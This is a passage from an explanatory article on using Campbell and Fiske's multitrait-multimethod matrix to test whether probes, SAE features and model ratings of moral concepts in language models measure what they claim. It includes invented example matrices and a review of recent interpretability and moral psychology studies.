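# Multitrait-multimethod tests of moral concepts in language models

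## Measuring a moral concept when no agreed labels exist

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations that psychologists use to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised it in 1959 for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as courtesy and honesty. Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models have a similar problem. They find patterns in a model's internal numbers and name them "care", "fairness" or "moral wrongness", but they have no agreed list of correct moral answers to check those names against. The matrix lets researchers check the names indirectly by comparing several measurements with one another, although nobody has yet published a complete matrix for moral concepts.

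In the matrix, a *trait* is the concept being measured, such as care. Calling it a trait implies nothing about the model's character. A *method* is a procedure that takes a model and a text and produces a score for a trait.

### Hidden states, directions and scores

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-word sentence produces at least 160 hidden states.

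A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space which researchers take to stand for a concept. To score a text they project its hidden state onto the direction: they multiply each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the direction, then add up the products. With *h* for the hidden state and *w* for a direction of length one,

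score = *w* · *h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

In a two-dimensional example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a text with hidden state (3, 1) scores 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and a text with hidden state (1, 3) scores 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0. The second text lies further along the direction, so if the direction stands for wrongness, it is also the more wrong of the two. Researchers also have to choose which layer to use and whether to take the last token's hidden state or an average over all tokens.

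*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) builds directions of this kind for care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, the six moral concerns in psychology's Moral Foundations Theory. For each concern, Reblitz-Richardson trained a simple classifier to tell 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones, then scaled its 2,048 weights to length one and used them as the direction. With so many weights and only 64 sentences, many different directions would separate the training sentences perfectly, so Reblitz-Richardson also refitted each classifier on resampled sentences to see how far its direction moved.

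Five methods recur in this research. A linear probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. A reading vector is a direction that researchers compute from contrasting texts, for instance by subtracting the average hidden state for descriptions of kind acts from the average for cruel ones. An SAE feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned vectors. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states while the model runs to change its output. A behavioral judgment is the moral rating or choice that the model gives when asked.

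### What accuracy leaves open

The usual evidence that a direction measures a concept is that its scores predict human labels on new texts. A wrongness probe could predict those labels by tracking something other than wrongness. Acts that people label wrong also tend to cause harm and draw disapproval, their descriptions tend to be upsetting, and in some datasets the word "morally" appears next to them. An attribute that is distinct from the trait being measured but tends to occur with it is called a *nuisance*.

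Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a line of algebra that even perfect accuracy cannot rule a nuisance out. Let *T* be 1 for a wrong act and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be 1 for a distressing text and 0 otherwise. Compare a score that equals *T* with one that equals *T* + 0.5*N*:

| Invented example | *T* | *N* | Score *T* | Score *T* + 0.5*N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He beat his elderly neighbor until she bled. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
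| He kept the money his friend had lent him. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| She held her father's hand as he died. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| She watered the plants. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AUROC, a common accuracy measure, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Both scores reach its maximum of 1 because they rank every wrong act above every other act. But the mixed score rates a deathbed scene as halfway to wrongdoing. Any weight on *N* between 0 and 1 would also give an AUROC of 1.

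This problem also occurs in practice. Klein trained many probes to score restaurant reviews for service quality, using data in which good service mostly came with good food. For the probes on Qwen2.5-7B that tied with the most accurate one, rewriting only a review's comments about the food moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between bad and good service. Training on reviews in which food and service varied independently removed most of this effect. This is probably harder to do for morality, because harm, distress and wrongness occur together in so much of what people write about wrongdoing.

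For moral concepts, the most obvious confound is vocabulary. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) took SAE features that had separated moral from neutral prompts and tested them on phrases with no moral content, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". The features were 70 to 99 percent as active on these phrases as on moral phrases with the same ending. When the word "morally" was removed from the moral phrases, the features' activity fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its former level. Probes have a related weakness. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports that a moral-versus-neutral probe reached about 95 percent accuracy after the first 4,000 steps of a model's training, on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". This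 mainly shows how early in training loaded words become easy to separate. Signs of anything more appeared only in a harder test with milder words and unfamiliar sentence types. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a probe meant to tell questions about rules from questions about consequences scored 0.594 on rewritten test items, while a plain keyword search scored 0.750.

Emotional tone is another candidate. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a narrator's mood while keeping the act the same. Negative moods made seven models judge acts less acceptable and positive moods more acceptable, enough to reverse up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts. The experiment measured answers, not hidden states, but a direction in those states that predicts the answers could easily reflect the mood as well as the act.

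A measure of a moral concept may also pick up related non-moral concepts. A rude remark, a risky shortcut and an ugly mural are all bad by some standard, but not morally. Liga and colleagues computed one good-versus-bad direction from moral phrases and another from phrases about prudence, manners, taste and evidence. The cosine between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.72 to 0.94 across 14 models. A "moral wrongness" direction may therefore largely represent being bad by some standard. The names given to SAE features can be even less accurate. For example, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a feature under "Care" that responds to medical information, including a passage on the symptoms of a kidney disease.

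A probe can be highly accurate even when there is fairly direct evidence that it doesn't measure the concept it is named after. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five kinds of ethical judgment that reached 84 to 95 percent accuracy in a 70-billion-parameter model. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the old and new wordings correlated only weakly. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate.

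### Why moral labels are not a criterion

When a trusted standard exists, psychologists commonly check a test by criterion validation, in which they give the test, obtain the standard measurement for the same people, and correlate the two. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of a multiple-choice spelling test meant to replace dictation. If pupils who do well on one also do well on the other, the new test is an adequate substitute. Researchers could check a probe for whether a sentence is in French the same way, because any French speaker can supply the right answer.

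Researchers have no agreed set of correct answers about what is good, so they use labels that record annotators' judgments. The most common source is ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote and judged many of the scenarios. The researchers discarded those on which the workers disagreed, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. These choices were sensible for a benchmark of widely shared judgments, but they mean that a probe with a perfect score on ETHICS has matched one population's judgments on cases selected to be easy.

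Annotators agree less when nobody filters out the hard cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) compared annotators' labels for five moral foundations in three collections of text, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Trained annotators reached 0.52 to 0.71 on tweets and 0.64 to 0.83 on Reddit comments, while crowd workers reached 0.33 to 0.44 on news. Carelessness could explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it, because random mistakes would not form habits that a classifier can learn. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) added a component to a text classifier that learned the habits of each of the 23 people who had labeled the tweets, and the classifier's average score for predicting individual labels rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100.

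People can also agree on a verdict and mean different things by it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had annotators judge 500 items adapted from ETHICS and, for many of them, pick the principles behind the judgment. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88 percent of the time. But on the everyday moral cases, the overlap between the principles they chose was only 0.42, where 1 would mean identical choices. One person used "wrong" to mean a broken promise and another used it to mean disrespect. A probe that predicts the shared verdict could have learned either concept or a blend of the two. Machidon and colleagues therefore use the majority label as a point of comparison rather than as moral truth.

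A researcher could reasonably reply that the trait is what most people judge to be good, not goodness itself. The labels would then be close to a criterion for the trait. But the researcher would have to give up stronger names for it, such as "goodness", because people's condemnation of an act does not settle whether the act is wrong. The reply also leaves the nuisance factors in place, because a probe can use loaded vocabulary to predict popular verdicts and then fail on a text that condemns something in mild words.

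### Construct validity and the effect of the method

Cronbach and Meehl argued that when "no criterion or universe of content is accepted as entirely adequate", as when a moral concept has no agreed labels, researchers need construct validation. In their usage, a construct is an attribute that researchers postulate but cannot observe directly, such as proneness to anxiety. Researchers work out what the construct predicts about many other measurements and check whether those predictions hold, rather than relying on one decisive comparison.

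Their illustration is an imagined test that might measure anxiety. It correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt thinking, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which supports the anxiety interpretation as much as the other three correlations do. If the test really measured academic ambition, as a skeptic might suggest, it should have shown some correlation with them.

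Labels are still useful evidence under this approach, but they don't settle whether a measurement is right. Cronbach and Meehl draw a comparison with the history of the thermometer. People first trusted mercury thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. The readings then proved more regular than touch, and a theory of heat explained why, so people stopped treating touch as the standard. Something slightly similar has happened with moral labels. Skorski and Landowska selected posts in which language models had found much more moral content than human annotators had, and an independent expert agreed with the models in most cases. But one expert's opinion is also a fallible measurement, and there is no theory of moral concepts comparable to the theory of heat.

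A few researchers have begun to apply this reasoning to directions in language models. In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a direction that seemed to track whether a model had done well or badly in a maze. It worked almost equally well whether the outcome was reported as a number or a sentence, as it should. But a direction fitted on outcomes the model knew about in advance kept only 24 to 55 percent of its above-chance accuracy on identical outcomes that came without warning. This suggests that the direction was related to how good or bad the outcome was but did not measure only that.

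The matrix organizes checks of this kind around one threat, the influence of the measuring procedure. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a "trait-method unit", meaning that part of the score comes from the trait and part, called *method variance*, comes from the measuring procedure.

Pupils tend to rate a popular classmate as polite, honest and hardworking largely because they like him. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1934 study in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and of honesty correlated .74. The ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with scores on a word-association test of courtesy. The association test was noisy, which partly explains the low correlation, but even allowing for the noise, the correlation should have been several times higher if both methods had measured the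 same trait. The ratings apparently depended more on who was rating, and how, than on courtesy.

For language models, the matrix tests whether a measure of care agrees more with quite different measures of care than with a measure of fairness made in the same way. This takes at least two traits and two methods. With a single method, a high correlation between care and fairness could mean that the concepts are close, or only that the same procedure produced both scores. This ambiguity is hard to resolve for Reblitz-Richardson's six directions for moral concepts, which all come from one kind of probe and one recipe for writing sentences. They point somewhat the same way, with an average cosine of 0.26. Directions for non-moral concepts, built by the same recipe, had an average cosine of only 0.013, so the recipe alone does not explain the overlap. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the moral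 directions could still overlap because they share an emotional charge. More probes of the same kind would probably pick up the same charge.

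## The Campbell–Fiske matrix and how it is read

A second, quite different method would remove some of this ambiguity. Suppose researchers score the same few hundred sentences for care, fairness and sanctity (the concern with purity and degradation), both by training a linear probe for each concept and by asking the model to rate how strongly each sentence involves it. Each sentence then has six scores, and the researchers can correlate each pair of scores across the sentences. Psychologists usually compute these correlations across people, but they arrange them in the same way.

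### The blocks of the matrix

Six scores give 15 correlations. In the invented matrix below, values in parentheses are reliabilities, and values in bold are correlations between two measures of the same concept.

| | Care, probe | Fairness, probe | Sanctity, probe | Care, rating | Fairness, rating | Sanctity, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, probe | (.75) | | | | | |
| Fairness, probe | .42 | (.71) | | | | |
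| Sanctity, probe | .35 | .31 | (.67) | | | |
| Care, rating | **.64** | .30 | .24 | (.73) | | |
| Fairness, rating | .31 | **.60** | .19 | .40 | (.69) | |
| Sanctity, rating | .25 | .21 | **.56** | .33 | .29 | (.65) |

Campbell and Fiske named the regions of such a table with the prefixes "mono" (same) and "hetero" (different):

| Plain name | Original name | Entries | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Monotrait-monomethod values (reliability diagonal) | 6 | .70 |
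| Same-trait agreement | Monotrait-heteromethod values (validity diagonal) | 3 | .60 |
| Same-method overlap | Heterotrait-monomethod triangles | 6 | .35 |
| Baseline | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangles | 6 | .25 |

The baseline consists of correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, such as care measured by probe and fairness measured by rating (.31). The correlation between fairness measured by probe and care measured by rating (.30) is a separate entry because it involves two other scores, so the baseline correlations form two triangles that need not match.

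Reliability is how closely a method's results agree when it is repeated. To measure it, researchers could retrain each probe on new sentences, or reword the rating question, and correlate the old scores with the new ones. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, which runs from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible (validity). Agreement between two probes that differ only in their random seed is very near the reliability end. Agreement between a probe and a written answer is much closer to the validity end, though the two methods still share a model and a set of sentences.

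### The four criteria

Campbell and Fiske ask four things of a matrix:

1. Same-trait agreement should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to justify looking further.
2. Each same-trait value should exceed the baseline values in its row and column. The .64 for care has to beat .31, .30, .25 and .24.
3. Each same-trait value should also exceed the same-method overlap for that trait. The .64 for care has to beat .42 and .35 among the probes, and .40 and .33 among the ratings.
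4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern throughout. In the invented matrix, care and fairness are the closest pair and fairness and sanctity the most distant, both within each method and in each half of the baseline.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergence, meaning that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. The other three concern discrimination, meaning that measures of different traits are distinguishable.

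The third criterion is the strictest because it directly compares the influence of the concept with that of the measuring procedure. Campbell and Fiske expected most measures in psychology to fail it, and most of the ones they collected did. When officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership, none of the 11 variables passed.

Physical apparatus can have the same problem as ratings. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1937 study that measured rats' hunger and thirst with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with itself on a retest (.83 and .92). The box and wheel measures of hunger correlated only .48. The wheel scores apparently reflected, in large part, how much a rat runs in general, whether it is hungry or thirsty.

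Two concepts can also seem related when measured by one method, but show little correlation across methods. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses correlated .64, which, taken alone, suggests a general attitude to authority. But when researchers paired the interview with a checklist of descriptive traits, the father–boss correlations were .08 and .19. Even the interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss did not agree (−.10).

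Of the four traits that Campbell and Fiske reprint from the 1934 data on schoolchildren, only "school drive" met the second criterion, with a same-trait correlation of .16. The criterion looks easy to meet, and they remark that it may seem not to need stating.

Campbell and Fiske's best example used ratings of 124 clinical psychology students by themselves, their teammates and staff. Assertiveness passed the strict criterion when compared with four other traits that earlier analysis had picked out as distinct. In the full set of 22 traits, none of those that closely resembled another passed consistently. A pass therefore shows only that a trait is distinct from the others in the matrix. A probe for care might be clearly distinct from a probe for sanctity but indistinguishable from a probe for physical harm, and a matrix without the harm probe would not show this.

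When two methods fail to converge at all, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations. Both methods may fail to measure the trait, one may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. For example, what a probe picks up as care and what affects the model's answers about care could be two different properties, in which case better probes would not help.

### Equal agreement with opposite results

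The next invented matrix has exactly the same same-trait agreement as the one above.

| | Care, probe | Fairness, probe | Sanctity, probe | Care, rating | Fairness, rating | Sanctity, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, probe | (.90) | | | | | |
| Fairness, probe | .80 | (.86) | | | | |
| Sanctity, probe | .76 | .72 | (.82) | | | |
| Care, rating | **.64** | .53 | .50 | (.88) | | |
| Fairness, rating | .54 | **.60** | .45 | .78 | (.84) | |
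| Sanctity, rating | .51 | .47 | **.56** | .74 | .70 | (.80) |

The mean same-trait agreement is .60 again, but the mean same-method overlap is .75 and the mean baseline is .50. This matrix meets every criterion except the strict one, which it fails in every comparison. A researcher who reported only that probes and ratings agree at .60 could not tell the two matrices apart. One who also looked at reliability would probably prefer the failing matrix, because its mean reliability is .85, compared with .70 for the other.

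A simple model shows where these numbers could come from. Suppose each score is a sum of three parts:

score = trait + method + error

The trait part is the same for both measures of care. The method part is the same for all three probe scores on a sentence, for instance because every probe reacts to upsetting words. The error is independent for each score. Each score is scaled to have a variance of 1, of which *t* comes from the trait, *m* from the method, and the remaining 1 − *t* − *m* from error. Let φ be the correlation between two traits, and assume for now that the two methods' effects are unrelated to each other and to the traits.

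Because each score has a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores equals the variance they share:

- Care by probe and care by rating share only the trait, so they correlate *t*.
- Care by probe and fairness by rating share only what the two traits have in common, so they correlate φ*t*.
- Care by probe and fairness by probe share that and the method part as well, so they correlate φ*t* + *m*.
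- Care by probe and a repeat of the same measurement share trait and method, so the reliability is *t* + *m*.

Working backward from the averages gives the shares in each matrix:

| | Formula | Passing matrix | Failing matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-trait agreement | *t* | .60 | .60 |
| Baseline | φ*t* | .25 | .50 |
| Same-method overlap | φ*t* + *m* | .25 + .10 = .35 | .50 + .25 = .75 |
| Reliability | *t* + *m* | .70 | .85 |
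| Trait correlation | φ | .42 | .83 |

The failing matrix is more reliable only because its method share is larger. A probe that reacts to upsetting words will react to them again on the next run, and this consistency counts toward its reliability. Subtracting the baseline from the same-method overlap gives *m*. Campbell and Fiske use the same subtraction to estimate method variance when the measures are about equally reliable.

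The strict criterion requires *t* to be greater than φ*t* + *m*, or equivalently

*m* < (1 − φ)*t*

In the passing matrix, the right-hand side is .35 and the method share is only .10. In the failing matrix, the right-hand side is .10 and the method share is .25. The failing matrix has a larger method share, and its concepts are so closely related that even a small method share would make it fail. If care and fairness actually correlate .83 across the test sentences, a method share just over .10 is enough. A matrix can therefore fail even though the probes could be decent measures of two concepts that the sentences hardly ever separate.

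Noise can also make a method look worse than it is. Suppose extra noise halved the reliability of the ratings in the passing matrix. All correlations between ratings and probes would be multiplied by √½, or about .71, so same-trait agreement would fall from .60 to .42. The probes' correlation with each other would stay at .36, so the margin would shrink from .24 to .06 even though the probes had not changed. This is why Campbell and Fiske insist on reading every value beside the reliabilities.

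The assumption that the methods are unrelated matters even more. A distressing sentence could raise all the probe scores and all the ratings together. If the two methods' effects correlate at μ, then μ*m* is added to both same-trait agreement and the baseline. With *t* = .35, *m* = .35, φ = 0 and μ = .71, same-trait agreement is .35 + .25 = .60, same-method overlap is .35 and the baseline is .25. These are the averages of the passing matrix, but here the method accounts for as much of each score as the concept does, and the concepts are unrelated.

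The gap between same-trait agreement and the baseline is the same under both interpretations, (1 − φ)*t* = .35. Campbell and Fiske conclude that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning some variance specific to the trait beyond what the methods share. They also recommend including at least two traits that should be independent. If such a pair has a clearly positive baseline, the methods probably share a source of variance.

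### Factor models

Psychologists later tried to estimate these shares directly by fitting statistical models to the whole matrix. The one closest to the original idea is the *correlated traits, correlated methods* model. It gives each trait and each method its own factor, an unobserved variable that contributes to several scores. A factor's weight can differ from score to score. Traits can correlate with other traits, and methods with other methods.

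This flexibility requires many parameters. With three traits and two methods, the model has 12 weights, six error variances, three trait correlations and one method correlation. That is 22 unknowns, but six scores supply only 21 variances and covariances. Adding a third method gives 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns, but the extra values add little information if the correlations within each block are nearly equal. In that case, fitting the model still cannot separate correlations among the traits from correlations among the methods.

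An estimation program searches step by step for the best-fitting values. When very different values fit about equally well, it may never reach an answer, or it may reach an impossible one, such as a negative variance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that such failures are frequent even in data simulated to follow the model.

The usual remedies simplify the treatment of methods. One requires the method factors to be uncorrelated. Another, the *correlated uniqueness* model, drops the method factors and lets the leftover parts of scores made by the same method correlate freely. It normally assumes that leftovers from different methods are unrelated, so fitting it to the passing matrix would support the reading with a trait share of .60 and could not reveal the alternative. A third approach, *correlated methods minus one*, picks one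 method as a reference and gives it no method factor. The other method factors describe departures from the reference. If the language model's ratings were the reference, "care" would mean whatever the ratings measure, including any bias in them. Marsh and colleagues report that experts still disagree about which model to use.

Marsh and colleagues propose returning to the 1959 criteria, but applying them to correlations corrected for random error. Researchers first collect several indicators of each trait-method combination, such as three or more questions, and fit a model that separates what the indicators share from random error. This model usually needs no method factors, so it rarely fails to converge. Researchers then calculate a standard error for each comparison between the corrected correlations, which lets them test every criterion statistically. For language models, the indicators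 could be probes trained on separate samples, or several wordings of one rating question. It would be easy to write enough test sentences to meet the suggested minimum of about 200 cases.

Their worked example uses data on 18,047 eighth-graders and covers five traits, including self-concept, intrinsic motivation and achievement, with five school subjects in place of methods. Same-trait agreement averaged .43, compared with a baseline of .15. The data met the strict criterion by an average of only .04, and the margin for mathematics was zero.

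Even that average makes the results look somewhat better than they were, because achievement correlated about .76 across subjects and pulled up the mean for all five traits. Intrinsic motivation and career aspirations correlated .74 with each other within a subject, but each correlated only about .3 with itself across subjects, so both clearly failed the comparison with each other. Campbell and Fiske stated their criteria for individual values, and a matrix of moral concepts should be read the same way, because averaging could let one easily measured concept hide two poorly measured ones.

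Marsh and colleagues also treat the two dimensions of the matrix as interchangeable, because school subjects are of interest in themselves, not a source of measurement error. Campbell and Fiske had already observed that one tester's unwanted response habit may be another tester's trait. Similarly, emotional charge in a language model is a nuisance for someone measuring care but the trait of interest for someone studying emotion.

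### Two questionnaires as two methods

Researchers have already applied part of the matrix to personality in language models, though not to morality. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models a 300-item and a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The study grew to include 18 models and appeared in a journal in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

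A model that answers a questionnaire once gives only one score per trait, but calculating a correlation requires many. Serapio-García and colleagues therefore told each model to answer in keeping with 50 short biographies, one at a time. They combined these with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model. They chose each answer by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options on the scale.

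To pass, a model's correlations between the questionnaires had to be higher for the same trait than for different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Flan-PaLM 540B, a large model trained to follow instructions, passed with a same-trait average of 0.90 and a different-trait average of 0.39. GPT-3.5 Turbo had nearly as high a same-trait average, 0.84, but failed because its different-trait average was 0.55. Llama 2 70B, which had no instruction training, had correlations near zero throughout. In the detailed results, seven of the 18 models reached the 0.40 threshold, but a summary table in the same work puts two of those seven just below it.

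The 0.40 rule adds a large margin to the second criterion. The passing matrix above meets all four of the 1959 criteria, but it would fail this rule because its margin is only .35. However, the rule leaves out the strict criterion, because it does not compare same-trait agreement with the correlation between different traits on the same questionnaire.

For the best models this omission probably makes little difference. In the additive model, trait, method and error variance sum to 1, so same-method overlap can exceed the baseline by at most 1 minus the same-trait agreement. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the average overlap is therefore at most .39 + .10 = .49, far below the same-trait agreement of .90. The strict criterion would be easy to pass, but mainly because the two questionnaires agree so closely, which might be because they are nearly the same method.

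The two questionnaires differ in length, wording and theoretical origin, but in both the model rates statements about itself on a five-point scale, under the same biographies, and its answers are extracted in the same way. A tendency to choose flattering answers would affect both. The trait share for Flan-PaLM 540B would be .51 if effects of this kind produced the whole baseline of .39, and .90 if they produced none of it. The averages fit both figures equally well.

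Campbell and Fiske met this problem in a 1952 study that measured people's personalities with an inventory, self-ratings and peer ratings. They judged that the inventory and the self-ratings shared method variance because both relied on what people reported about themselves. Same-trait agreement averaged about .52 between those two, but only .33 between the inventory and the peer ratings, and .39 between the self-ratings and the peer ratings.

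Two questionnaires are therefore better described as two versions of one method. Agreement between them shows that a model can maintain a described character across many differently worded questions, which models without instruction training could not do. It does not show that the character extends beyond questionnaires. Serapio-García and colleagues came closer to a second method by prompting models to have particular traits and then analyzing the models' social media posts. Questionnaire answers and behavior can differ considerably, as later evidence on models' moral judgments will show.

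### Circuits in place of traits

Some researchers want to apply the matrix to a model's mechanisms as well as its scores. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework from 2026, applies it to *circuits*, which are small sets of model components that together carry out a task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another completes a range of years with an end year that is later than the start year.

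In this version, each circuit is treated as a trait and each procedure for finding circuits as a method. One procedure is activation patching, in which researchers replace a component's activity with its activity on a different input and see how the output changes. Another starts from the model's weights. Researchers run every procedure on every task and measure the overlap between the resulting sets of components by dividing the number of components in both sets by the number in either. There is same-trait agreement if patching and weight analysis select the same components for the name task, and same-method overlap if patching selects the same components for the name task and the year task.

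Some overlap will occur by chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Two random sets of 12 heads would share one head on average, an overlap of about .04. The sets chosen by real procedures could overlap more than this for reasons unrelated to the task, for instance if patching tends to select heads near the output.

Mechanistic Validity requires same-trait agreement to exceed same-method overlap, which is Campbell and Fiske's strict criterion from 1959. It also requires same-method overlap to exceed the baseline, a condition they did not set. Treating this second condition as a test of quality is a mistake. The difference between same-method overlap and the baseline is the method share *m*, so an ideal procedure with no method variance would have an *m* of zero and fail.

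Circuits found by the same method may also overlap heavily because the model uses the same heads for both tasks. If patching on the name task and weight analysis on the year task (the baseline pair) also select those heads, the model probably does share them across tasks, unless both methods favor those heads for some other reason.

A matrix of circuits would not replace a matrix of moral scores, because it compares model components rather than texts. Even if two procedures agreed completely on which attention heads matter for judgments about care, the scores researchers derive from those heads could still track distress more closely than care.

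## Which moral concepts to compare, and on which test sentences

How hard the strict criterion is to pass depends on which concepts are in the matrix. In the additive model, a trait passes when *m* < (1 − φ)*t*. Suppose care has a trait share *t* of .60 and the only other trait is unrelated to it, such as whether a sentence mentions a city. Then φ is about 0, and care passes with any method share *m* below .60. Care cannot fail in this case, because the three shares sum to 1 and the method share cannot exceed .40. If the other trait is kindness and φ is .95, care passes only when the method share is below .03, which is true of few measures.

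The correlation φ also depends on the sentences. If five equally large groups of sentences each involve one moral concern and none of the other four, any two concerns correlate at −.25 before anyone runs a model. Care and fairness correlate almost perfectly if every cruel act in the set is also unfair and every fair act is also kind. Researchers therefore have to choose traits and sentences together.

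Useful comparison traits are those a moral measure could plausibly pick up by mistake, such as other moral concerns, non-moral norms, and emotional tone. Researchers have also compared moral value with grammatical and economic value, and have compared rules to consequences.

### Moral foundations and the harm-based alternative

Moral Foundations Theory is the most common source of moral traits in this research. It holds that moral judgment draws on several sets of intuitions that are available to people everywhere, but that cultures develop to different degrees. In *Mapping the Moral Domain*, Graham, Nosek and colleagues (2011) built the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure five of them: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which they also call purity). Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three are the *binding*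 foundations because they hold groups together. Later versions of the theory divide fairness into equality and proportionality.

People's scores on the foundations are correlated. Some indirect evidence comes from Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. For the three binding foundations combined, alpha was .92 in *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* and .85 in *A Bayesian approach to reveal the key role of mask wearing*. If the three were unrelated, an alpha of .92 would be impossible, and an alpha of .85 over their 18 questions would require questions about the same foundation to correlate at about .8, which is implausibly high for a questionnaire. The alphas for care and fairness combined, .79 and .77, are weaker evidence, because two unrelated foundations could produce them if questions about the same foundation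 correlated at about .5.

Some of this correlation may arise because people answer every question in the questionnaire on a similar six-point scale. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021) reports that existing statistical models of the questionnaire fit poorly, but that one built with a multitrait-multimethod approach fit well in several large samples. The grouping into individualizing and binding foundations also varies between societies.

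Using the human correlations as targets for a language model would be a mistake, because they are correlations across people. Someone who values loyalty, for example, tends to value authority as well. A language model's matrix correlates scores across sentences, and a sentence about betraying a friend need not involve authority. The two kinds of correlation could therefore differ widely even if the model represented the foundations exactly as people do.

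The main rival to Moral Foundations Theory is the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people judge an act more immoral the more they see it as harming someone. On this view, people who condemn an impure act that looks harmless see some harm in it, perhaps to the person's character or to society. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* supports this view with a review of how papers from 1990 to 2019 defined and measured purity. The review found that "purity" covered a mix of ideas whose main common feature was their contrast with obvious harm to another person.

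Neither theory is about language models, but each suggests a pattern that researchers could look for across sentences:

| Correlation across sentences | If the foundations are distinct | If perceived harm underlies them |
|---|---|---|
| Care with fairness, or loyalty with authority | Moderate | High |
| Care with sanctity | Low | High |
| Sanctity with perceived harm | Low | High |
| Foundations with one another, among sentences that people rate as equally harmful | The same groups remain | Near zero |

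The last row is the most informative, because both theories allow some positive correlation in ordinary text. Testing it requires human ratings of perceived harm rather than counts of physical injuries, because dyadic morality is about what people see as harmful.

The evidence from people is mixed. *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* (2013) cites earlier findings that harm violations mainly provoke anger and purity violations mainly provoke disgust, which suggests two separate domains. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, compared harmful and impure acts that people did to themselves or to others. Perceived harm predicted moral judgment about equally well in both cases, but perceived impurity predicted it better for acts people did to themselves. This gives harm the more general role but suggests that purity adds something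 beyond harm. In *The Interplay Between Absolute Language and Moral Reasoning*, the effect of absolute wording on people's endorsement of care and fairness depended on their scores on a largely harm-based measure of moral reasoning, but its effect on their endorsement of the binding foundations did not. If harm lay behind all five foundations, the scores should have mattered for the binding ones too.

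Language models fit neither theory neatly. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* computed directions that contrast one foundation with another, and measured how far apart Reddit posts about the two foundations scored along them, in units of the spread within each group. Loyalty and authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 units apart in all 14 models. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12, which does not match the individualizing and binding pattern. The researchers treat the separation between foundations as support for pluralism, but differences in topic could produce some of it, because posts about purity probably mention food, sex and religion more often than posts about cheating.

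A reasonable matrix would include a close pair such as loyalty and authority, a distant pair such as care and sanctity, and perceived harm as a separate trait.

### Moral and non-moral norms

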